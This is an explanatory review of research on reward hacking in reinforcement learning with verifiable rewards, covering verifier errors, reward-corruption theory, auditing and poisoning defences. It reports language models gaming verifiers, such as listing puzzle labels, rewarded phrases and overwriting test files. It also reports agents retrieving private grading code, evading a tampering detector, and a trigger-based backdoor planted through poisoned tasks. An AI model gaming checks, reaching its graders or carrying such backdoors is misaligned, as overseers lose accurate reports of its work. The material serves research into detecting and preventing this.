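For some tasks, a developer can test a model's answers directly, whatever data the model was trained on. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) turns the results of these tests into rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, traces the name to a published training recipe called Tülu 3 and reports that most open reasoning models now use the method. RLVR is inexpensive, and many developers have assumed that it is hard to cheat. But the verifier, the program that checks the answers, makes mistakes, and a model trained on its results learns from those mistakes too.

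### One step of training

A training step starts with a prompt, such as an arithmetic problem with a known answer. The model writes several answers, perhaps eight, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random. The verifier compares each answer with the answer key and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

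Suppose the verifier accepts two of the eight answers. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one has −0.58. If one of the accepted answers is wrong, it still gets +1.73, the same as the correct one. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

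### What different verifiers check

Proof checkers are the strictest verifiers in use. In the formal language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every finished proof. A sound kernel will reject any invalid step, however unreliable the model that wrote the proof.

People still disagree about what such a check establishes. After the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026, a critic objected that Lean's kernel had checked only how the proof was assembled, not whether the argument holds. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) replies that for a formal proof these are the same thing, because if a sound kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms the proof uses. The remaining risks are a fault in the kernel or the software around it, and a formal statement that does not express the intended theorem. In this case,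 the people who produced the proof did not choose the statement's wording, because it comes from Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics.

Mistranslated statements are common in the problem sets that developers use to train and test models. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The claim that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers looks obvious but is false in Lean, because 2 − 3 + 3 = 3. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks for faults of this kind on 13 versions of five well-known problem sets, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, but many are only warnings and the same problem can appear in several versions, so this is not the number of faulty problems. Of these findings, 398 came with mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample. One mistranslated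 problem had assumptions that contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a model could "solve" the problem without doing the mathematics.

The software around the kernel can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20, a bug let one command report success when the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, depended on this bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem in a separate file, and comparator confirms that the submitted proof is of exactly that theorem, uses only permitted axioms and, in its strictest mode, passes several independently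 written kernels. It does not check whether that person stated the theorem correctly.

Answer matching works for any problem with a short final answer and needs no formal proof. A program extracts the answer and compares it with a key. Its most common error is rejecting right answers in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that such programs accept are right. But the programs accept only 86–93% of right answers on average, and 35–58% in general science. They can also accept wrong answers in odd cases, as when one program accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

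Test suites, which run a model's program on chosen inputs, more often err by accepting wrong programs. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks in repairing real software, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. With one attempt, the attacker succeeded on 18.4%.

The loosest verifier is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a second model, the judge, applies to an essay or a piece of medical advice. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the judge credits the first and last, the reward is 7/10. Models used as judges tend to accept too much, and some have approved a reply that was just a single colon.

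### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

Early studies of verifier errors mostly treated them as random. A right answer then earns a reward with probability 1 − β and a wrong one with probability α, where β is the false negative rate and α the false positive rate. The difference between these probabilities is J = 1 − α − β. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the sign of J largely determines whether training helps. If J is positive, the model still learns, but more slowly. If it is zero or negative, more training does not help and may make the model worse. A verifier with α = 5% and β = 10% has J = 0.85, well above zero. At the same J, false positives tended to do more damage than false negatives.

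Some models seem to tolerate many random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves J at only 0.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were right. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed. Some of Qwen's apparent tolerance may also come from knowledge the model already had. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, a related Qwen model could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, so it had probably seen them before, and training it on completely random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points.

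Real verifiers usually make repeatable errors rather than random ones. A program that accepts a particular wrong answer once will accept it every time, so a model can learn to produce it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added repeatable errors to a verifier for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their models solved about 20% of the problems before training and about 90% after training with an error-free verifier.

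In one test, the verifier also rewarded any reply that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and then mostly did the sum properly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% in a clean run. When the rewarded word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model had learned to write Python code it could not run and then make up the output.

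Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by two measurements they could make before training. They measured how often the rewarded phrase already appears in the model's answers, and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would get from a faultless verifier. Rewarding a common phrase leads to collapse if the phrase is associated with wrong answers. If it is associated with right answers, training reaches a plateau, because the verifier soon rewards every answer and the model has nothing more to learn from. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers mostly disappeared from the model's answers.

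The error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to the results. A verifier that accepted any answer within a set distance of the right one caused a plateau. The researchers then made it accept wrong answers on only one side of the right one. This halved the range of errors it accepted, but the results got worse, especially for one of the two models. They think the one-sided version taught the models to aim too high or too low.

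False negatives did less harm, even in an extreme case. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese and kept improving.

### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a mistake that comes from a reasonable way of checking answers. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels each train as going east or west. The model has to find a rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so the usual verifier applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that each one comes out in the right group, rather than comparing the rule with an answer key. A model can therefore pass by listing the answers it was given (train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and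 so on) without finding any rule.

To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car, kept the colours and other attributes the same, and tested the model's original answer on the renamed puzzle. A rule like "has a red car" still works, but a list of train names fails because there is no longer a train 0. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check but failed after the renaming.

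Each model made one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 took the shortcut of listing the labels in 4 of them, and its small version, GPT-5 nano, did so in 368. On the hardest 250 puzzles, nano listed the labels 184 times and found a real rule for only 3%. A medium-sized version, GPT-5 mini, took the shortcut 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 83 times at high, though it also solved many more puzzles properly at higher effort. Some answers disguised the list as a rule that a train goes east if it contains any of several named cars.

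The researchers say that only models trained with RLVR take the shortcut, but their comparison is weak evidence for this. None of the eight models without RLVR took the shortcut, but neither did two of the three Olmo models known to have been trained with it, and the researchers only presume that the GPT-5 models were. Olmo 3.1, which had more RLVR than the otherwise similar Olmo 3, took 13 shortcuts, while Olmo 3 took none.

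Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, identically except for the verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the two ways of scoring agreed until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles stalled, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the renaming check gave the rewards, the gap stayed near zero. This was one run per verifier, but the difference is large and has an obvious cause. A model could presumably still get past the renaming check by listing each eastbound train's full description instead of its name, though that is more work.

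### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a much milder effect from the mistakes in an existing test suite. The suite comes from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, wrote about 105 more tests per exercise. Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 of the exercises. Five runs got their rewards from the original, leaky tests, and five otherwise identical runs got theirs from the extra tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing the results.

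The leaky tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests. Some of these failures were caused by the extra tests themselves, which sometimes rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or ran out of time. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs and classed 47.57% as truly wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36.4% to 60.5%. This part of the study was exploratory, and the estimate was 68.84% before Zhang identified more of the faulty tests. Treating every failure on stricter tests as a bug therefore overestimates how leaky the original tests were.

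Rewarding wrong programs seems to have done the model little harm. On 292 exercises that neither group had trained on, the models trained with the stricter tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to count a difference below 1.5 points as harmless. That limit was generous, since training itself had raised scores by only about 1.6 to 2.9 points. A loss of 0.74 points, the top of the interval, would be a quarter or more of that gain. The study therefore rules out serious damage at this scale, but not a loss that a developer would care about.

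False positives also made up about the same share of rewarded programs at the end of training as at the beginning. Zhang then ran two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although only one run had enough statistical power to detect a modest increase. The models were already writing most of the same kinds of wrong program before training. On the most affected exercise, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a trick. The leak did distort the developer's view of progress, because the training reward was 8.37 points higher with the leaky tests, with no matching gain in held-out scores.

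### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. In some runs a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided which rubric criteria each answer met, and in others a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the answers, but only for evaluation, not for training.

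Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Some of the rise under the weak judge may have come from the model running out of real improvements to make. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, that model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

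The judges' most common mistake was to mark a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only some of its parts. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to tell a patient to stop taking a drug and to call a doctor, a judge might accept an answer that mentions only the doctor. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

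The panel is an imperfect standard because OpenAI made one of its members and both training judges, and models can share errors. Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion probably makes the figures too low, if anything. A more serious limitation is that each setting had only one training run.

Better judging also could not fix flaws in the rubrics themselves. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. When the same panel judged without a rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving something out. The strong judge applied the rubric fairly well,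 but the rubric did not describe a good answer, just as a valid Lean proof can prove the wrong theorem.

### Why some mistakes spread and others do not

A verifier's error rate does not explain these results. Before training, about 15% of the programs that passed Zhang's leaky tests failed the stricter ones, but this had little effect. Some of the errors that Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced were rare at first, yet they led to collapse.

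A better explanation is that some of the checker's mistakes reward a habit the model can reuse. Starting with "Certainly" works for every sum, a list of labels works for every train puzzle, and adding more material to an answer meets more criteria on almost any rubric. A faulty program that passes three tests in one exercise is no use in the next, so the model can learn little from its success. Zhang's 55 different wrong programs fit this explanation, but it remains an inference because none of these studies varied how reusable a mistake was while keeping everything else the same.

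How often a model is rewarded for right answers seems to matter too. When the verifier accepts both right and wrong answers in a group, they all get the same advantage, so training does not favour the wrong ones. In Zhang's study, all the accepted programs were false positives in only 12–14% of the groups that had any. The models in the train puzzles took most of their shortcuts on the hardest puzzles, where they rarely found a real rule. A developer who gives a model tasks far beyond its ability may therefore be teaching it to look for mistakes in the verifier.

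A model also has to be capable of finding the checker's mistake and train long enough to find it. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the longest runs lasted 800 steps. Leading developers train far larger models for far longer, so his reassuring result may not apply to them. The rest of the evidence has a similar weakness. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 46 studies that trained a model. Of these, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and few trained one with more than 32 billion parameters.

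A model that can change its verifier doesn't need to find a mistake in it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives models an arithmetic game in which they must combine numbers to reach a target. The model's solution is in one file and the tests are in another, which the model can overwrite. Cheating is easy to measure because the tests pass even though the solution is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that only two of eight models learned to cheat from the rewards alone. They also trained six models first on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of RLVR, and their real performance collapsed. According to OpenAI, some of its agents got into the company's research computers in July 2026 and retrieved private grading code. A verifier that a learner can reach in this way is no longer independent of the learner.

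### Testing the verifier before training

Security engineers look for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of strange inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies this to verifiers. Ray's program takes a task with a known answer, generates many bad replies, and gives each one to the verifier under test and to a stricter version. Any reply that only the verifier under test accepts is worth investigating.

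Ray planted bugs in three simple verifiers. The one for mathematics accepted 83% of wrong replies, mainly because it took the first number it found as the answer. Requiring the reply to mark its final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing numbers more exactly cut it to zero on the same replies. A search that could see only the rewards found an exploit in the mathematics verifier within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. But Ray did not train a language model, and chose both the bugs and the replies that revealed them, so these figures are weak evidence about verifiers in real use.

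He also tried some existing verifiers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 replies that the stricter rules rejected. All 10 contained the right number without marking it as the final answer, so they broke a formatting rule but were not plainly wrong. Another, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 bad replies, but it had failed to read any of them and would presumably have rejected good replies in the same form.

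A developer can also test the verifier on answers from the model that is about to be trained. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted the false positives, which passed the leaky tests but failed the stricter ones. The exercises with the most false positives in this sample were mostly the ones with the most in training (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the worst 18 test suites would have removed about half of the false positives. Sampling this way takes little compute, but it requires a stricter set of tests for comparison.

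Neither method is likely to catch a behaviour that is very rare before training. If one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that the verifier always accepts, a check of 1,000 answers will probably miss it. But a training run like those of Egashira and colleagues, with 256 answers per step for 500 steps, would produce the phrase about 13 times even if training did nothing to encourage it. The developer therefore needs to keep checking the verifier on the model's new answers throughout training.

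Using a better verifier occasionally during training helps more with some errors than with others. When Egashira and colleagues used a faultless verifier for one step in every ten, the runs that had levelled off recovered, though they were slower. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it for every second step, and the model usually still produced the rewarded phrase alongside correct work. Patching the verifier also has limits. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that its developers retrained to reject the meaningless phrases it had been accepting. This prevented collapse in their tests, but a new search found other phrases that such retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

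### Poisoned tasks with an untouched verifier

An attacker may not need any mistake in the verifier, because RLVR also depends on the tasks and answer keys. Even a program that works correctly will reward a wrong answer if it matches a wrong key. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced answer keys with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of the keys lowered the model's average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. Those errors only made the model less accurate, but an attacker can choose tasks that teach it something specific.

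Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor without changing the verifier. They added poisoned tasks containing a trigger, which made up less than 2% of the training set. Harmful replies to these tasks received large positive rewards and refusals received negative ones, so each round of training made the harmful replies more likely. The models performed as well as before on ordinary tasks, but when the trigger was present, their safety performance fell by an average of 73% across several benchmarks. The effect also extended to kinds of harmful request that were not in the poisoned data.

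Two per cent is a large share compared with the attacks on pretraining text, but RLVR training sets are small. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical prompts, so 2% would be about 250. Developers often take such prompts from public collections, where an outsider could contribute that many. Neither fuzzing the verifier nor comparing it with a stricter one on the same poisoned tasks would reveal the attack.

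## Why a reward signal cannot reveal its own errors

A developer who trains a model with an automatic verifier has a log of every prompt, answer and reward. But the rewards all come from the verifier, so the developer needs some other source of information to identify its mistakes, such as wrong answers it accepted.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines the problem for any agent that learns from rewards. The agent moves between states, such as the rooms of a house. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want, but the agent receives only an observed reward. The reward is corrupt when the two differ. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its observed reward was high, but it lost every race, so its true reward was zero. The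 definition also covers faulty sensors, deceived supervisors and agents that take control of their own reward. A corrupt state can give the same wrong reward on every visit, so the error does not average out over many visits as random noise does.

### Pairing each world with its mirror image

An agent's regret is the gap between the true reward it earns and the most it could have earned if it had known the world it was in. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the worlds it might be in. Everitt and colleagues proved that if the true rewards and the corruption can take any form, every policy (way of choosing actions) has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy.

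The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. A step that earns r in the original earns 1 − r in the mirror image, so if the agent earns G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror image.

Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn in the original world. The most that any policy could earn in the mirror image is t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one is at least (M − m)/2. Since M − m is also the worst possible regret in the original world, applying the argument to the world where this gap is largest proves the theorem.

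Suppose a household robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen. In one possible world, water has short-circuited its sensor, and the true rewards are 0 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen. In another, the kitchen reading is wrong, and the true rewards are 1 in the shower and 0.4 in the kitchen. Over 100 steps, a robot that stays in the shower has a regret of 60 in the first world, and one that stays in the kitchen has a regret of 60 in the second. The robot minimizes its worst-case regret by splitting its time equally between the two rooms, which gives a regret of 30 in either world.

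Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because if any corruption is possible, observed rewards may have no connection to the true ones. But limiting the corruption is not enough by itself. They proved that an agent choosing among 100 states, of which at most two are corrupt, can still lose 99% of the available reward, even if it treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. The agent eventually settles on the state that looks best on the evidence, and that state may be corrupt.

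### Rising reward with falling correctness

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply similar reasoning to language models. They divide a model's answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The average reward is then the share of correct answers plus the share of accepted errors. This average can rise while the model gets worse, as in the following invented figures.

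| | Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.40 |
| After training | 25% | 35% | 40% | 0.60 |

The verifier now accepts 60% of answers, up from 40%, but only 42% of the accepted answers are correct, down from three quarters. The first change alone would have raised the share of correct answers by 15 points, to 45%. The second lowers it by 20 points, to about 25%. Moya and colleagues show that if p is the share of answers accepted and q is the share of those that are wrong, correctness falls whenever p times the rate of increase of q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of increase of p. The developer sees only p, which would also have risen from 40% to 60% if the model had ended with 45% correct answers and 15% accepted errors.

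### Why accepted errors gain on correct answers

Training can change the balance between correct answers and errors the verifier accepts, even though both receive the same reward. To find out when this happens, Moya and colleagues studied gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the model's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

For each kind of answer, there is a direction in which moving the parameters raises the logarithm of its probability fastest. Call these directions c for correct answers, e for accepted errors and n for rejected answers. Accepted errors gain on correct answers when the following sum is positive:

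(e − c)·(c − n) + q|e − c|²

Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. Accepted errors contribute to the reward in proportion to q, so the more common they are, the more training pushes the model towards them. This term is never negative, and it can reinforce itself because it grows with q.

The first term, leakage, depends on what the different kinds of answer have in common. Suppose correct answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, and accepted errors are longer still. Training that moves the model from rejected answers towards correct ones makes its answers longer, which favours accepted errors even more than correct ones. If accepted errors are shorter than correct answers, leakage is negative and works against the bias.

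The researchers tested the formula on a contextual bandit, a simple learner that chooses among fixed answers to each prompt. Two thirds of its answers were accepted at the start. In one version, leakage began at −1 and the bias at 4q, so accepted errors should initially have gained ground only if they made up more than 25% of accepted answers. When errors began at 10% of accepted answers, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. The researchers then kept the 30% but changed the features of the rejected answers so that leakage began at −3, and correctness no longer fell. The rejected answers therefore affected which accepted answers became more common.

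### What the complete training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues then proved that a developer can't tell from a complete record of training, including every prompt, answer, reward, parameter and gradient, whether the verifier accepted any wrong answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of a model's answers. In one world all the accepted answers are correct, and in another a quarter of them are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so the model gets the same updates and goes on to write the same answers. An alarm based on the record will go off equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

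A developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong still cannot tell which ones. For any possible world that contains both correct answers and accepted errors, there is another with the same record in which the two are swapped. Any method the developer uses to judge a particular accepted answer will be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds.

No method that relies on the record is guaranteed to remove even some accepted errors without also losing correct answers. Any change that makes accepted errors rarer in one world makes correct answers rarer in the world where the two are swapped. The same problem affects common safeguards, such as penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. That penalty limits how much the rate of accepted errors can change, but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls.

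The most important assumption behind these results is that nobody knows anything in advance about which answers are right. The results also assume that the verifier stays fixed, because a developer who improves it during training adds information from outside the record. The growth formula requires gradient flow, but the argument about detection applies to any training method that uses only the record. The limits remain even if the verifier rejects some correct answers, because this only adds to the worlds that fit the record. The theorems rule out only a guarantee that covers every world that fits the record, so a monitor may still work well on a particular task.

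### Feedback from other states

One way to add information is to make sure some states are free of corruption. For instance, a robot's designers might check its sensors thoroughly in the laboratory. This has limited value if the robot can learn only about the laboratory while it is there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it gets no evidence from other states that a corrupt state's reward is too high.

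Everitt and colleagues therefore propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and in both of them the agent observes that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. These values must be right, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent would observe only the reward of the state it was in, 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and could not rule out that both are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

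If at most k states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one state known to be safe or from more than 2k others. With k = 3, observations from seven other states are enough, because at most three are wrong and the other four agree. This assumes that the errors come from the states where the agent receives the information. If a supervisor misjudges showers, the robot will receive the same wrong judgment in every room.

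Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the agent picks two actions independently. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only the rating. Suppose the action it carries out tampers with the rating by adding 10. Because the agent chose the other action independently, every action it asks about gets the same bonus on average, so training does not favour tampering. The proof requires that the bonus not depend on which action the agent asks about.

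An experiment tested this in a simulated building where an agent collected apples. Its feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks that it could push. An ordinary agent learned to tamper with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected almost nothing. Two versions of the decoupled agent tampered in 6% and 12%, and the better one scored nearly as well as an agent with secure feedback, which also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Much of the improvement came from the ratings, which already took an action's later consequences into account, since agents that got ratings for the actions they carried out tampered in only 18% and 26% of episodes. The ratings also came from a network trained on the true rewards, so in effect the supervisor already knew how to do the task.

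Decoupling would not help with a verifier that scores the answer itself incorrectly. A verifier that accepts any reply containing a certain word will make the same mistake wherever the model queries it from.

When no such feedback is available, an agent can still benefit from knowing that corrupt states are rare. It can choose at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest observed reward. This is called quantilisation. In the earlier example with 100 states, two of them possibly corrupt, the best threshold is 0.86 and the expected loss is at most about 26% instead of 99%. This bound requires many states with high true rewards. In a small simulation with four good squares and one corrupt one, a standard agent averaged a true reward of 0.01 and the best quantilising agent averaged 0.77, though its results varied widely between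 runs.

### Auditing a sample of accepted answers

A developer training a language model can add information by auditing, which means checking some of the accepted answers with a more reliable method. Moya and colleagues use the audit results to correct each training step. They estimate which parameter change would make the wrongly accepted answers found by the audits more likely, and then adjust the parameters in the opposite direction.

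Correcting accepted errors can also make correct answers less likely, because the two often have features in common. Projected audit correction avoids this by removing any part of the correction that would change the total share of accepted answers, so whatever share accepted errors lose goes to correct answers. At any given moment, it makes these errors rarer and correct answers more common if it is stronger than the push towards errors from the verifier's rewards.

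The proof assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model might produce. In practice, a developer can audit a random sample of answers and give each error found more weight to make up for the ones missed. At an audit rate of 25%, each error found counts four times. The estimate is right on average, but it becomes noisier as the audit rate falls.

In the bandit experiments, projected correction with full auditing made accepted errors rarer and correct answers more common throughout. Without the projection, accepted errors and correct answers both became rarer at first. When the researchers audited only a fixed subset of answers, more errors remained at the end, and the correction had little effect on a neural network when the subset was small.

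They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits by a given rule. The verifier checked only the last of the six pairs. Each prompt included a hint that got this pair right and at least one other wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. At the start, 30.5% of the model's answers were correct and another 39.1% were wrong but accepted. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits, nearly all were correct. These figures are averages over five runs.

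| Share of accepted answers audited | Correct, with projection | Accepted errors, with projection | Correct, without projection | Accepted errors, without projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

At the lowest audit rate, projected correction used an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. Most of the improvement came from the audits. The projection did not improve the final results, but it helped the model learn sooner. With full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct after five rounds with the projection and 65.6% without it.

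This was an easy case for auditing because there was one obvious way to cheat, the model already used it often, and the audits were never wrong. Such a small number of audits would probably miss an error that was still rare, so a developer would have to keep auditing in case training made it more common. But if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the verifier, the two together are a stricter verifier, and the theorems apply again to the answers that pass both.

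### What developers already know

Real developers always know more than these theorems assume. Moya and colleagues accept that knowledge of the task can rule out some of the worlds that fit the record, in which case their impossibility proofs may no longer apply. How much this helps depends on what the developer knows.

Suppose a developer has good reason to think, from earlier tests, that a model can solve at most 35% of a set of problems. If the average reward reaches 0.60, at least 25% of the model's answers must be wrong answers that were rewarded. The developer can then tell that there is a problem, but not which answers are wrong. Knowing something about the form of a right answer can help identify them. In the train puzzles, researchers knew that a real rule should still work after they renamed the trains, so they could pick out the answers that only listed names.

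Knowing that a verifier's errors are random would be even more useful, because *Rate or Fate?* found that training then still works if the verifier does better than chance. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' result. With random errors, every wrong answer earns a lower average reward than a right one, but in their case the wrong answers that the verifier accepts earn the full reward every time. Egashira and colleagues tested cases in between. A verifier that always rewarded the word "python" had ruined their models' arithmetic. When it rewarded the word 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% training was almost normal.

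A developer who has measured the false positive rate α and the false negative rate β can also correct for them. Replacing each reward r with (r − α)/(1 − α − β) gives right answers an average reward of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0. With α = 5% and β = 10%, an accepted answer earns 1.12 and a rejected one −0.06. The correction works only on average, so a wrong answer that the verifier always accepts still earns 1.12.

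Such measurements can also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A developer who measured α before training might therefore greatly underestimate it by the end.

Relying on knowledge of how earlier models cheated has a similar weakness. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector on examples of agents tampering with the blocks, and it caught every episode of tampering by another agent trained in the ordinary way. They then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector flagged tampering. This agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector.

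## Checking by independent sources and separately trained models

A second source can catch an error only if it would not make the same error itself. Suppose five sources answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that one source being wrong about a question makes it no more likely that another is, the probability that at least three are wrong is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or 5.8%. The majority is then much more reliable than any single source. If four of the sources copy the fifth, the majority is wrong whenever the fifth is, which is 20% of the time. An attacker who controls three of the five sources decides the majority answer to every question.

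Someone who sees only five matching answers can't tell whether they came from five independent sources or from one source and four copies. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, and one source answering yes makes yes four times as likely as no, then five independent sources that all answer yes make it 1,024 times as likely. One source and four copies still make it only four times as likely. A person who looks up the temperature in Paris on five weather sites may feel sure of it, but if all five republish the airport's reading, the last four add no evidence.

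### Votes from invented sources

An attacker can outvote honest, independent sources by inventing enough fake ones. Suppose an attacker adds four fake sources to the five honest ones, and all four give the same wrong answer. The right answer now needs five of the nine votes, so it wins only if every honest source is right, which happens 33% of the time. With six fake sources, it never wins. Sybil attacks like this cost very little, so an open vote gives little protection against a determined attacker.

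One defence is to count owners instead of websites. The roughly 150 websites of the Pravda network would then count as one source, but somebody would first have to find out who owns each site. Giving more weight to accounts with a good record also helps, at least until an attacker has had time to build up accounts with good records.

### Splitting the training data

Voting among separately trained models can limit how much poisoned training data changes the final answer. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided a training set into k parts, trained a separate model on each part, and took the most common answer. A hash of each item's content determined which part it joined, so adding one item could not move any of the others. They also fixed the order of training and the random seeds, so each model depended only on its own part of the data.

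Suppose 50 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, classify a picture, and 38 label it "cat" and 12 label it "dog". Adding or removing one training item affects only one model, which in the worst case switches from "cat" to "dog". After 12 such changes, "cat" still wins by 26 votes to 24, but a thirteenth could produce a tie, and the result would then depend on the tie-breaking rule. In general, the number of poisoned items that can be added or removed without changing the result is about half the gap between the two leading labels. Altering an existing item can affect two models, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part, so the same vote withstands only six alterations.

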